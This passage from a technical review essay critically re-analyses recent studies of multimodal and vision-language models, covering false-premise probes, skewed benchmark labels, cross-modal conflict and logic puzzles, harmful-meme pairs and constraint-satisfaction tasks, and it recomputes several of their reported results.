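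Both figures come from comparing groups of unequal size. Each vision probe had to separate 500 questions with a false visual premise from all 1,000 questions with a true premise. A classifier that always answered "true" would be right 66.7% of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues don't describe weighting the classes to offset this. Qwen3-Omni's probe for sound scored 64.9%, which is lower.

Half of the true-premise questions were also about the other modality, which makes them easy to recognise. Suppose a vision probe spots every question about sound and gets a share a of the vision questions right. Then

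accuracy = (500 + 1,000a) / 1,500

The researchers also trained probes on the vision questions alone, with equal numbers of true and false premises. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this gave a = 79.4%, which the formula converts to 86.3%, within 0.3 points of the reported 86.0%. The best of the main results therefore corresponds to about 79% in a comparison where guessing scores 50%.

The even comparison is also the right one for judging how much the wording gives away. The table leaves out Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

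| Classifier's input | Vision | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| Question only, as a vector for the whole sentence | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| Question only, as weighted word counts | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Hidden states, seven models | 78.8–83.4% | 66.7–70.4% |
| Hidden states after removing text features | 76.7–80.7% | 65.0–69.5% |

The researchers don't state the class ratio behind the word-count results, but it was probably even, since they compare those results directly with probes that had an even ratio.

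A classifier can identify false premises well from the question alone because of how Qwen3.5-27B wrote them. It replaced a detail in a description of the scene with another, which can fit badly with the rest of the sentence. One false premise, for example, mentions synthesised electronic music reminiscent of a 1950s jazz club. Another adds a phrase about a loud and angry tone instead of replacing one, so it is longer than the true version. A selectivity check would not catch these clues, because they are real patterns in the questions that carry over to new ones.

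To remove the influence of the text, the researchers found the directions in the hidden states that best predicted the sentence vectors, subtracted them, and trained new probes on the remainder. For sound, the new probes still scored 65.0–69.5%. This is well above chance, because the 66.7% baseline applies only to the uneven comparison. But all seven probes scored below the word-count classifier even before the subtraction, so the result is no evidence that the models compared the question with the soundtrack. The hidden states might still contain a mismatch signal that these probes missed, since each probe had only about 750 training examples for vectors of thousands of numbers.

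For vision, the probes still beat the word counts by 3 to 7 points. This is some evidence that the models compare the text with the picture. But the subtraction removed only what the sentence vectors capture, and those vectors predict the answer less well than word counts do, so clues in single words could have remained. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text classifier might also close the gap. A more direct control would be to run each model on the same questions with clips from other scenes and train the probes on those hidden states. Any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the wording.

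It is also wrong to treat the whole gap between probe and answer as a failure to act. A word-count classifier that never sees the clip reaches 73.4%. When asked directly about visual premises, the seven models that seldom reject average between 50.1% and 54.4% over true and false ones. Even if these models perceived nothing, there would therefore be a gap of about 20 points, because the classifier learned from labelled examples what false premises look like in this dataset. Only the part of the gap beyond that can be evidence that models perceive something they don't use.

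### A probe that is too good

Baichuan-Omni-1.5 is missing from the table because its probes were 99.9% accurate for vision and 100% accurate for sound. The model itself rejected 13.8% of the false visual premises and 0.6% of the false audio ones. Its probes performed best at layer 2, where the model has done little of the processing needed to relate the word "blue" to a maroon shirt several minutes away in the video.

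Nguyen and colleagues attribute the probe's near-100% score on Baichuan to raw outputs from the vision and audio encoders, which they call trivially separable. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because both versions of a question come with the same clip and so should produce the same encoder outputs. Something else must have differed between the two sets of hidden states, such as the prompt formatting or the way the software saved them. The researchers leave Baichuan out of some of their averages, but a fault in one model's data is also a reason to check the others. A simple test would be to run the same questions through Baichuan without any clip. If the probe still scored near 100%, its score would reflect an artefact.

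### Feeding the probe into the answer

The researchers then used the hidden states to change the models' answers. For each model, they trained a small non-linear classifier on 500 labelled questions to estimate the probability that a premise was false. They added a bonus to the score L of each rejection option:

L′ = L + σ(γ(g − α)) × (sΔ + δ)

Here g is the classifier's probability, sometimes squared, and Δ is the lead of the best ordinary answer over the best rejection option. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, so a more confident classifier gives a larger bonus. The constants γ, α, s and δ are tuned for each model, and a small further term corrects any preference for one rejection option over the other. The model's weights and hidden states do not change.

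Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on true and false premises, rose from 38.0% to 53.0% across the eight open models. When the drop in the score on true premises was capped at three points, the gain was 9.9 points instead of 15.0.

The larger gain is weaker evidence that a model can detect false premises. A model that rejected every question would score 0% on true premises and, if it always chose the right kind of rejection, 100% on false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Choosing the right kind is easy because it depends only on whether the question asks about something visible or audible. A model could therefore gain 12 of the 15 points by rejecting everything, without being able to detect false premises.

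Random rejection cannot explain the 9.9-point gain in balanced accuracy, because the loss of accuracy on true-premise questions is capped at three points. A model that answers about 65% of those questions correctly would reach the cap after rejecting only about 5% of all questions at random, and its balanced accuracy would rise by about half a point. The larger gain requires some ability to tell true premises from false ones.

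That ability may come from the added classifier. For the seven models other than Baichuan, the classifier was right on 70.2–72.3% of all the questions, about as often as a classifier that counts words. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions might have produced similar gains when put into the same formula, but the researchers report no such control. The intervention is fairer than the one El-Shangiti and colleagues used for counting, because its bonus depends on what the classifier reads, while theirs contained the correct answer. It shows that a trained classifier can find something useful in the hidden states, but not that the useful part came from the video or that the model could have used it.

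Among the seven models that seldom reject, the false premise had a small effect on the models' own scores, measured without an added classifier. The correct rejection option had the second-highest score on 23.0% of false-premise questions, compared with 15.2% for the same option on the true versions. However, an oddly worded question might have the same effect without any clip.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers to see which answer those states would produce. In those seven models, the probability of the correct rejection peaked at 21% or less for visual premises, compared with 17% for an even split between the six options. The lens is unreliable for some models, but these results give little support to the idea that the models compute the right answer and then lose it.

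### When nearly every right answer is "No"

A dataset's labels can also cause the confusion between rejecting and detecting. Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, studied videos whose soundtrack doesn't fit the picture, such as a barking dog with the sound of a car. They filtered existing benchmarks for severe contradictions and found that "No" was the right answer to 92% of the 1,281 resulting examples, so a model that always answers "No" would score 92%.

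They therefore compared three ways of training VideoLLaMA2-7B on a larger set of about 6,300 questions with equal numbers of both answers. The simplest version places the sound after the pictures in the input. The second interleaves them by time, and the third also hides one modality at random during training. The final column shows the calculated result if the rates stayed the same but 92% of the right answers were "No".

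| Training | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Overall | Overall if 92% were "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound after pictures | 55.5% | 44.1% | 49.8% | 45.0% |
| Interleaved by time | 46.9% | 51.1% | 49.0% | 50.8% |
| Interleaved, one modality hidden | 35.1% | 65.2% | 50.2% | 62.8% |

All three versions perform at chance on the balanced set. On the skewed set, the last version would seem to beat the first by almost 18 points, but only because it answers "No" more often.

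Sudheer and colleagues explain this mistake clearly but seem to make it themselves with another model, InternVideo2. Its accuracy dropped from 60.1% on the full benchmark to 27.8% on the conflict set, and they argue that a score below 50% means the contradictions actively misled it. That would follow only if the two answers were equally common. On a set where 92% of the answers are "No", a model that ignored its input and answered "Yes" about three quarters of the time would also score about 28%.

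The paper's evidence that VideoLLaMA2 detects conflicts internally is also thin. The experiment switched off attention heads one at a time on 100 examples. The paper labelled 21 heads as resolving conflicts because switching off each one raised the rate of failed answers by at least one percentage point, which takes only one extra failure in 100 examples. The paper infers that the model detects the conflict in layers 15–18 and overrides it later, though it acknowledges in its appendix that the evidence is only correlational.

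### Conflicts that need an explanation

Open-ended questions avoid a model's bias toward "Yes" or "No". *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) presents about 3,400 of them, built from 25 templates. Some spread complementary facts across video, sound, image and text. In others, the inputs contradict each other, and the model has to work out which to believe. In one video, a man riding a board down a sandy slope falls when its nose digs into the sand, while a voice says that the front of the board snapped off. Asked what caused the fall, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the false claim.

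That model had the highest overall score of the models tested, 73.17%, while people scored 88.64% on a sample of 250 questions. The best open model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 43.98%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because an earlier model from the same family generated the questions.

Contradictions did not always make questions harder. When video and sound disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65.0% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 36.7%. When the conflict also included a still image, they scored 85.6% and 77.8%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of conflict: ten open models averaged 5.5% when a voice gave a false cause for a visible event, but 61.6% when the recording included a disclaimer, such as a remark that the ruler shown is only illustrative.

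Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the 56-point difference to the disclaimer and to the still image in those questions, since the image can resolve a conflict between video and sound. The two kinds of question differ in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Removing the disclaimer from half of the recordings and the image from half of the questions would separate the two effects.

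They also report that 86–95% of the open models' failures came from following one modality and ignoring the others. The design of conflict questions makes this likely. If a voice in the recording gives a false cause, the most obvious wrong answer is to repeat it, whether the model failed to detect the real cause, detected it but didn't connect it with the spoken claim, or connected the two and relied on the claim.

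The attention measurements don't show which of these happened. In three open models, attention in the middle layers was spread more evenly over text, sound and image when the answer was correct, with entropy 0.02 to 0.17 bits higher out of a possible 1.58. Some question templates are much easier than others and use different inputs, which may explain part of this difference. The average division of attention was also almost the same for conflicting and complementary inputs.

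### The blue banana

A picture that contradicts common knowledge gives a cleaner test because the question's wording can stay the same. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for each object's colour. At the last layer, the models favoured the pictured colour over the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases. The researchers then asked whether the hidden states recorded the picture less well in the remaining cases.

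There was little sign that the models represented the image more weakly when they failed. In each model, the average distance between the hidden states for a blue banana and those for the original yellow one was close for failures and successes, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. These distances were measured before the layer where "blue" typically overtakes "yellow". Linear probes at an early layer were also about equally confident in both groups. This evidence is stronger than that from the probes for false premises, because it compares failures with successes under the same wording.

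It is less clear that the probes detected the colour. They seem to have separated recoloured pictures from originals, since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues list probes trained on specific attributes as a more targeted test. The probes might have told the pictures apart by traces of the editing alone. The distance between hidden states has the same weakness, because it grows with any difference between the two pictures.

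They also patched hidden states from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. Replacing the states at all positions changed 60–84% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. In most models, replacing only the states at the image positions produced nearly all of this effect. No answer moved the other way in 900 runs, which the paper presents as confirmation of a one-way causal effect. But the inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so they could hardly have made a model answer "blue". The experiment shows that the answer depends on the image positions at that layer, but not why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana. Explaining that would require correcting failed runs, as Jung and colleagues did for the talking animals.

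The researchers tried to correct failures by adding the same fixed vector to every picture's hidden states. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and original pictures. This and a variant based on a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models, using the best layer for each, a net gain of 4 to 11 correct answers on 293 test pictures. The vector pushes every picture towards looking recoloured, and the usual colour was always wrong in this test, so a general bias against usual colours could produce the gain. Applying the same vector to ordinary yellow bananas would show whether the models had become better at using the picture or only more likely to give an unusual answer.

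## Logic puzzles with facts split between text, image and sound

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies inputs that agree rather than contradict each other, including puzzles that can't be solved from any single input. It concludes that the main barrier is integration, not perception. The models' performance did drop far more than poor reading or hearing would explain, but most of that drop seems to come from missing individual facts when several inputs compete, not from any special difficulty in joining facts.

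In one puzzle, a picture shows that Erin is friendly, text states that Erin is purple, and a voice says that Erin is red. Four written rules follow. A person who is friendly, purple and red is clean. A person missing only one of these attributes is soft if not friendly, big if not red, and scary if not purple. The model has to choose between "soft", "scary", "clean" and "big".

Each wrong option corresponds to one missed fact. A model that misses the picture will tend to answer "soft", and one that misses the voice will tend to answer "big". Counting how often the models chose each wrong option would therefore show which input they had missed, but Wang and colleagues don't report these counts.

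The picture is a simple diagram with printed labels and the voice is synthetic speech, so the model only has to recognise written and spoken words. The name "Erin" already connects the facts, so the model doesn't have to match a sound to a place in a picture, which the colour question about the trumpet does require.

### Six ways to distribute the facts

Wang and colleagues tested four omnimodal models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 puzzles for each condition. They distributed the facts in six ways. These are the average scores, where guessing would give 25%:

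| Arrangement | Facts in the three modalities | Mixed inputs | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same fact three times | 90.7% | 96.4% |
| Alternative | Three facts, each enough for the answer | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Entailment | Three facts on one chain of rules | 77.9–83.2% | 96.0% |
| Independence | One useful fact, the rest irrelevant | 70.3% | 94.5% |
| Contradictory | Each fact supports a different answer | no right answer | – |
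| Complementary | Three facts, all necessary | 52.0% | 94.6% |

For Equivalence, Alternative and Entailment, the text-only version has one deciding fact. The range for Entailment depends on which modality holds the last fact in the chain.

Wang and colleagues take the Entailment result as evidence that models struggle with reasoning chains that cross modalities. In their example, however, any one fact is enough to reach the answer, so the model doesn't need to combine modalities. Erin is bouncy, bright and friendly, and the rules lead from bouncy to bright, from bright to friendly, and from friendly to purple. A model that picks up only "bouncy" has to apply three rules instead of the one needed from "friendly", which may explain part of the drop.

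When the facts contradicted each other, the models' choices between modalities didn't match their strengths. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 chose the picture's answer 49.0% of the time, although pictures were its weakest modality in most of the other tests. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the recording, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Phi-4 Multimodal favoured the text.

### Below the weakest modality

The main result comes from the Complementary puzzles, where the answer requires all three facts.

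| Model | All in the picture | All in the recording | All in text | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 50.5% | 59.4% | 87.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 87.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 74.8% | 89.3% | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 80.0% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 79.1% |
| Average | 73.2% | 82.4% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

If a model's only weakness were reading pictures, the split version should be no harder than the all-picture version, because the model has to read only one fact from a picture instead of three. But on average, the split score was 21 points lower than the picture score, so weak perception of one input can't be the only cause. Phi-4 is the exception, with a split score within a point of its picture score.

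Wang and colleagues go further and argue that uneven perception would always put the split score between the best and worst modalities. That holds if a model loses each fact separately. Let v, a and t be the chances of getting one fact from the picture, the recording and the text. Then

all in the picture = v³, all in the recording = a³, all in text = t³

split = v × a × t

The split score is the geometric mean of the other three, which for the average scores is 83%.

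But a model may also ignore or misread a whole input at once. In that case, an all-picture puzzle loses its three facts together, and the picture score V is simply the chance of taking in the picture. With A and T as the scores for the recording and the text, a split puzzle fails if the model loses any one of its inputs:

split = V × A × T

The average scores now give 57%, well below the weakest modality's score and close to the 52.0% that Wang and colleagues observed. Perception errors alone can therefore produce a score this low if they affect more than one input.

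Results for individual models help to test this explanation. The first prediction in the next table multiplies each model's three single-modality scores. The second uses scores from the Independence puzzles, which measure how often a model uses a fact from one modality when the other inputs are also present. On these puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 50.8% when the fact was in the picture, 90.8% when it was in the recording and 84.1% when it was in the text.

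| Model | Predicted from single-modality scores | Predicted from single facts in mixed inputs | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 26% | 30% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 39% | 49.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 62% | 48% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 65% | 21% | 79.1% |

Qwen2.5-Omni provides the best evidence against a pure perception account. It scored at least 87.5% in every modality alone, but only 49.9% on split puzzles. Under a pure perception account, multiplying the three single-modality scores gives a prediction for split puzzles that is, if anything, too low, because each score also includes errors in applying the rules, and multiplying counts those errors three times.

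The second prediction accounts for most of this loss without assuming any further failure to join facts. Baichuan and MiniCPM scored almost exactly what their use of single facts predicts, and Qwen scored higher. Allowing for lucky guesses changes the predictions for Baichuan, Qwen and MiniCPM to 37%, 43% and 51%, still within about seven points of the observed scores. The calculation assumes that a model loses each fact independently and that irrelevant facts interfere about as much as relevant ones do. If both assumptions hold, the remaining question is why the models fail to use even one fact when other inputs are present. When Wang and colleagues moved the irrelevant facts from the image to the other modalities, Qwen's use of a fact shown in the image fell from 73.3% to 50.8%.

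Phi-4 scored far too high for this account to explain, and it may have used a shortcut. In the published puzzle, three of the four rules contain the word "not", and the right answer comes from the one that doesn't. If the other puzzles follow the same pattern, a model could choose that rule without using the facts. Running the puzzles with the facts removed would reveal such a shortcut, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

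### Listing the facts before reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran further experiments on Baichuan, Qwen and MiniCPM to look for the cause. They used the Independence puzzles, so the results don't directly show what goes wrong when a puzzle requires all three facts.

They first asked the models which of four facts appeared anywhere in the mixed inputs. The models answered almost perfectly, so the facts must have reached the language model in some form. This question is easier than the puzzle, though, because the right fact is one of the options and the model only has to match it.

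They then divided the puzzle into two prompts. In the first, they asked the model to list the facts in the picture, the recording and the text. In the second, they gave it the rules and the question, with its own list still in the context. Accuracy rose substantially in all three models.

In the published example of this method, Qwen lists the right three facts but attributes the pictured fact to the text, the written fact to the recording and the spoken fact to the picture. It still solves the puzzle, because the rules don't depend on where a fact came from. The same confusion would matter if a question asked what the voice said about something in the picture.

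The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to think step by step, so the models' answers often begin with a list of facts too. In one published answer to a Contradictory puzzle, Qwen lists the pictured and spoken facts but omits the written one. Checking these lists in the failed runs would take little work. A missing fact would mean that the model had lost it before applying any rule, while a complete list would point to an error in the reasoning.

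Wang and colleagues also changed how Qwen's attention divides between positions. Attention gives position j a weight of

w_j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

Here s_j measures how well position j matches the position collecting information, and the sum runs over all available positions. The temperature τ is normally 1. A higher value spreads the weights more evenly, so one input is less likely to dominate the others.

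Raising τ in the first four layers improved accuracy, while changing it in middle or late layers had little effect. This intervention on the model fits the idea that inputs compete early. The gain appears only in a plot whose accuracy axis runs from about 70% to 80%. Since the unmodified model scored 75.2%, the gain is probably about five points at most, far less than the 20-point gap to the text-only score.

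Wang and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from a probe for usefulness, which predicted whether a fact was relevant to the answer. Its accuracy was only moderate, and they conclude that the models can't clearly separate useful facts from distractors. But the probe's input was each attention head's average attention to a fact while the model wrote its answer, not the model's hidden states. A model that lists every fact before choosing between them will attend to all of them, even if its hidden states mark one as relevant. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models represent usefulness.

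### What changes when the facts become text

Two-step prompting gives the model more time, but it also changes how the facts are represented. The facts the model lists re-enter it as text, just as the glacier's name did once a model had written it out. Text substitution has the same effect, except that the researcher writes the text.

Comparing the two methods can still separate some causes. Let D be a model's score with the original inputs, L its score with its own list, and S its score with the true facts in text. Then

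S − L = the cost of errors in the list

L − D = the benefit of having a list

In the experiments with text rendered as images, these differences were 2.5 and 19.1 points for Llama 3.2 11B. The model could read the images well enough, so its encoder and adapter had not lost the content. But the 19.1 points combine at least two benefits, reading in a separate step and having the facts as text. The original hidden states may have held the facts in a form that the layers applying the rules couldn't use, which would be a representation gap at those layers.

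Giving the model's own list back to it as a picture or a recording could separate the benefits. The task would still have two steps, but the facts would no longer be text. If accuracy stayed high, dividing the task would explain the gain, whereas a drop would suggest that the form of the facts matters more.

### Captions, instructions and thinking

In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating such effects by adding different kinds of help to the same task. They showed models 16 examples of a hidden rule, such as reversing a row of shapes, then asked them to apply it to a new row. Each problem had two versions, one with pictures of the shapes and one with their names. Across 38 tasks, six open models scored an average of 20 points lower with pictures than with names.

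They chose five tasks with large gaps and added help in stages. They told the model to infer a shared rule but did not say what the rule was, let it reason at length, and gave it captions naming the shapes in every picture.

| Help, added in stages | GPT-5.4, names | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, names | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |
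| Instruction | 84.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Thinking | 100% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| Captions | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.4 reached 99.0% without being given captions, so an inability to recognise the shapes did not cause its earlier failures with pictures. It may still have needed captions, which a model can write for itself when it thinks at length.

With the instruction and thinking, Qwen3.5 still had a gap of almost 33 points, which the captions closed. This doesn't prove that perception had failed, because captions can also repair errors that arise after the model has recognised the shapes. In another experiment, Xue and colleagues turned thinking off, stated the rule and kept the 16 examples. Qwen3.5 reversed rows of seven pictured shapes correctly 93% of the time, which requires recognising all seven. It scored only 57% when the rule was to rotate the row by two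 places, compared with 100% when it had the shapes' names. Most of the rotation errors must therefore arise after the model has recognised the shapes.

The stages also can't measure how much each kind of help contributes by itself. For Qwen3.5, the instruction and thinking each lowered the score on pictures when used alone but raised it when used together. Adding them in a different order would have changed the gain attributed to each.

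Extra pictures could lower a model's score even when it did not need them. With the rule stated and a single picture, GPT-5.4 scored 81.0%. Adding the pictures from the 16 examples, without their answers, reduced this to 65.8%, while its score with names stayed at 100%. This drop resembles the competition between inputs in the logic puzzles, though all the pictures here belong to one modality. The effect is not universal, since the same change raised Qwen3.5's score from 45.4% to 54.6%.

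### The same evidence, the opposite conclusion

In *VisRes Bench*, Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) found a pattern much like that in *Compose and Fuse*. Models recognized single facts well and reasoned well in text, but did poorly when a task required both. They attribute the gap mainly to difficulty extracting visual features and translating them into symbols, not to reasoning.

Their puzzles show a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing. In the simpler set, each row follows a rule about colour, number or orientation, such as a rising number of objects. In the harder set, several attributes vary at once. GPT-5 scored 49.8% on the simpler puzzles and 34.4% on the harder ones. When the researchers replaced each photograph with a short description, such as "3 blue globes", its scores rose to 85.0% and 66.0%.

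For a single photograph, GPT-5 identified the colour correctly 97.6% of the time, the number of objects 94.2% and the orientation 49.6%. It was therefore weak at perceiving orientation, but leaving out the orientation puzzles raises its score on the simpler set to only about 56%, so this weakness explains a small part of the gap.

The 94.2% for counting is less reassuring than it looks. A grid contains eight visible photographs, and the answer options add four more. If the errors are independent, the chance of counting every photograph correctly is

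0.942⁸ ≈ 62% for the grid, and 0.942¹² ≈ 49% with the options

GPT-5 scored between 50% and 61% on four of the six kinds of counting puzzle. A model can solve some puzzles without counting every photograph, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Even so, small errors on single pictures could explain much of a large failure on the whole puzzle. They can't explain failures on the logic puzzles in the same way, because a model that recognises each of three facts 98% of the time would still recognise all three 94% of the time.

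Increasing the width and height of the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels also raised GPT-5's score, from 42.8% to 49.0% on the simpler puzzles and from 31.6% to 40.1% on the harder ones. The lower-resolution images evidently lacked some visual detail. The remaining gap to the text version could come from perception or from using what the model perceived, because the text version removes both difficulties.

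### Skills learned separately

These studies tested finished models, whose training may have included similar combinations. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled part of the training. They trained VLMs on single-modality tasks or isolated reasoning skills, then tested them on combinations of what they had learned.

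The models did well on the individual tasks but struggled with the combinations, so a complete lack of the component skills is unlikely to explain the failures. They combined skills better after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, than after training on example answers, so how a model learns a skill seems to affect whether it can combine that skill with others.

Making the models describe a picture before reasoning notably improved their performance, as did rewarding them for grounding their descriptions in the picture. Both methods, like two-step prompting, put visual information into words, so the gains do not show whether the models had lacked a usable representation or had one but could not use it.

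### Harm that requires both the picture and the words

Some combinations have no rule that a researcher can write down. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studies memes in which a harmless picture and a harmless phrase become harmful together. In one, a machine feeds out hundred-dollar bills beneath the words "look like a million bucks". The intended meaning is counterfeiting, but a VLM described the picture and the phrase correctly and still called the meme benign.

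An AI judge scored the explanations that six open VLMs gave for 96 of these memes. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture adequately, and at least 87.5% described the words adequately. Only 52.1% to 76.0%, depending on the model and prompt, adequately explained how the harm arises. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that the models perceive each part but fail to combine them. But explaining an implied meaning is harder than describing a picture, even when the meaning comes from text alone. Giving the models a written description of the picture would show how much of the difficulty comes from combining modalities.

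Asking the models to describe the picture and the words before judging each meme raised the open models' scores by an average of 17.5 points. Part of this gain probably came from reducing the open models' tendency to call harmless memes harmful. GPT-5.5, which did not have this tendency, scored 3.4 points lower with the same prompt.

Paired memes provide a better measure. Each pair contains a harmful meme and a harmless one that differ only in the phrase or only in the picture. Let C be the share of pairs where the model judges both correctly, and W the share where it gets both the wrong way round. Then

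flip rate = C + W

correct flip rate = C

A model that always answers "benign" has a flip rate and a correct flip rate of zero, however often it is right overall. Tossing a coin for each meme would give a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%, so neither rate means much without that comparison. Across all models and prompts, the highest correct flip rate was 35% on 457 pairs with different phrases, and 25% on 1,050 pairs from an older collection of real memes with different pictures.

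The two rates can also be combined into a measure of how well a model tells the memes apart:

C − W = 2 × correct flip rate − flip rate

This equals the rate at which the model labels harmful memes harmful, minus the rate at which it labels the harmless memes paired with them harmful. The same kind of difference distinguishes detecting false premises from merely rejecting more of them.

C − W leads to a different conclusion about one of Saha and colleagues' own training experiments. They rewarded models for connecting the picture with the words in their reasoning, and compared them with models trained only on the labels. On the pairs of real memes, Qwen2.5-VL's correct flip rate rose from 16.3% to 20.6%, but its overall flip rate rose from 18.5% to 30.9%. Saha and colleagues warn that this greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean reliable reasoning. C − W fell from 14.1 to 10.3 points,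 so the model reacted more often to a change of picture but became worse at telling harmful memes from harmless ones.

On the pairs with different phrases, C − W rose from 21.1 to 24.8 points. The picture stays the same within each pair, so a model could improve by learning which phrases tend to be harmful. Testing the model on the phrases alone would show how much of the gain depends on the picture.

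## Choices that must satisfy several visual constraints at once

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) asked VLMs to choose a set of items that satisfied several constraints at once. Each puzzle had up to eight cards, and each card listed six attributes of an item. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown one at a time, but only 19.75% of its choices from eight cards were valid. Dai and colleagues call this difference an integration gap. Much of it seems to come from requiring an immediate answer, since a similar model did far better when it could write out its reasoning.

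### A puzzle with four cards

The attributes are cost, weight, value, colour, type and a list of compatible items. Value plays no part in the constraints. A small puzzle of this kind might look like this:

| Item | Cost | Weight | Colour | Type | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 6 | yellow | alpha | B, C |
| B | 3 | 4 | red | beta | A, C, D |
| C | 8 | 5 | blue | gamma | A, B |
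| D | 4 | 3 | yellow | beta | B |

The model has to choose exactly three items with a total cost of at most 26 and a total weight of at most 16. At least one must be yellow, at most one may be of type alpha, and all three must be compatible with each other. The only valid answer is A, B and C, which together cost 24 and weigh 15. Item D is cheap, light and yellow, but it is incompatible with A and C.

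Every puzzle in the study has one valid answer. There are 4 possible trios with four cards, 20 with six and 56 with eight, so guessing would succeed 25%, 5% and 1.8% of the time. Gemma-3-27B scored 70.5%, 33.75% and 19.75%. The model is instructed to give only the names of the chosen items, so it has to find the right trio without writing any intermediate steps.

### Reading the cards from the full grid

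A card may be harder to read among seven others than alone, so the researchers asked four of the models the same questions about single cards while showing them the whole grid. They then kept only the eight-card puzzles for which a model had correctly identified every attribute of every card.

| Model | Puzzles kept, out of 400 | Valid choices in these | Valid choices in all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
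| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 362 | 5.80% | 5.75% |
| InternVL3-8B | 389 | 13.37% | 14.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 142 | 10.56% | 10.25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 8 | 12.50% | 4.75% |

Dropping the misread grids hardly changes the scores, except in the last row, which is based on eight puzzles. These reading errors therefore can't explain most of the failures. Gemma-3-27B was not included in this control, so its perfect reading was shown only on isolated cards. The smaller Gemma-3-4B also read every isolated card correctly, but it made at least one mistake on 258 of the 400 full grids.

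The model read the cards in separate runs, one question per card, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove it had all the facts available while choosing. In most VLMs, however, attention only moves information forward, so if the grid comes before the question, the hidden states at the grid's positions are the same whatever the question is. This partly resolves the concern, because the facts would then be present there both when the model reads a card and when it solves the puzzle. But the number of facts that reach the positions producing the answer may differ, since a question about one card requires six attributes and the puzzle may require dozens.

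### Retrieval, single constraints and paths

To test whether the models could find and name the right cards, the researchers described each target card by an attribute that no other card shared, such as a cost of 13. Four models returned the right names in 65.75% to 97.50% of eight-card puzzles, but scored only 5.75% to 12.50% on choosing a valid set. Trouble locating cards or formatting answers is therefore a small part of the problem. Because the retrieval task doesn't require comparing cards, it doesn't show which part of the comparison fails.

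Another control applied one group of constraints at a time. Fewer constraints also mean more valid trios, so a random guess is more likely to be correct. The scores therefore need a guessing baseline, calculated from the average number of valid trios.

| Constraints, eight cards | Valid trios out of 56 | Guessing | Scores of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.31 | 65% | 90.25–95.75% |
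| Cost and weight | 14.87 | 27% | 37.25–55.75% |
| Compatibility | 3.36 | 6% | 11.75–48.00% |
| All | 1 | 1.8% | 6.00–14.25% |

The models already struggle when they only have to add up three costs and three weights, or check three pairs for compatibility. Suppose that a model handles each group as well in the full puzzle as it does separately, and that its successes are independent. Its score on the full puzzle would then be the product of the three scores. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B this gives

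0.9525 × 0.495 × 0.2975 ≈ 14.0%

and the observed score was 13.25%. The prediction is 4.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 6.0%, and 4.7% for Gemma-3-4B, which scored 11.75%. Only Gemma-3-12B did clearly worse than predicted, with 14.25% against 25.6%. Independence is a rough assumption, but for three of the four models there is no sign that combining the groups adds a difficulty of its own.

Compatibility is the most useful constraint, but the models seem to make little use of it in the full puzzle. A model that applied only compatibility and guessed among the remaining trios would be right at least 1/3.36 ≈ 30% of the time. None of the eight models in the study scored that high with pictures.

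The researchers also tested whether models could find the cheapest route between two points when each card showed one connection and its cost. The right route always had three connections. As the number of cards rose from 4 to 16, accuracy fell from at least 94% to between 13.25% and 42.50%, although the models read every card correctly when it was shown alone. Every wrong connection cost more than the whole right route, so the three cheapest cards always gave the answer. This shortcut makes the models' failures more surprising, but it also makes the task a poor test of comparing routes. Dai and colleagues report the same pattern in a stricter version without these cues.

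### The same puzzles as text

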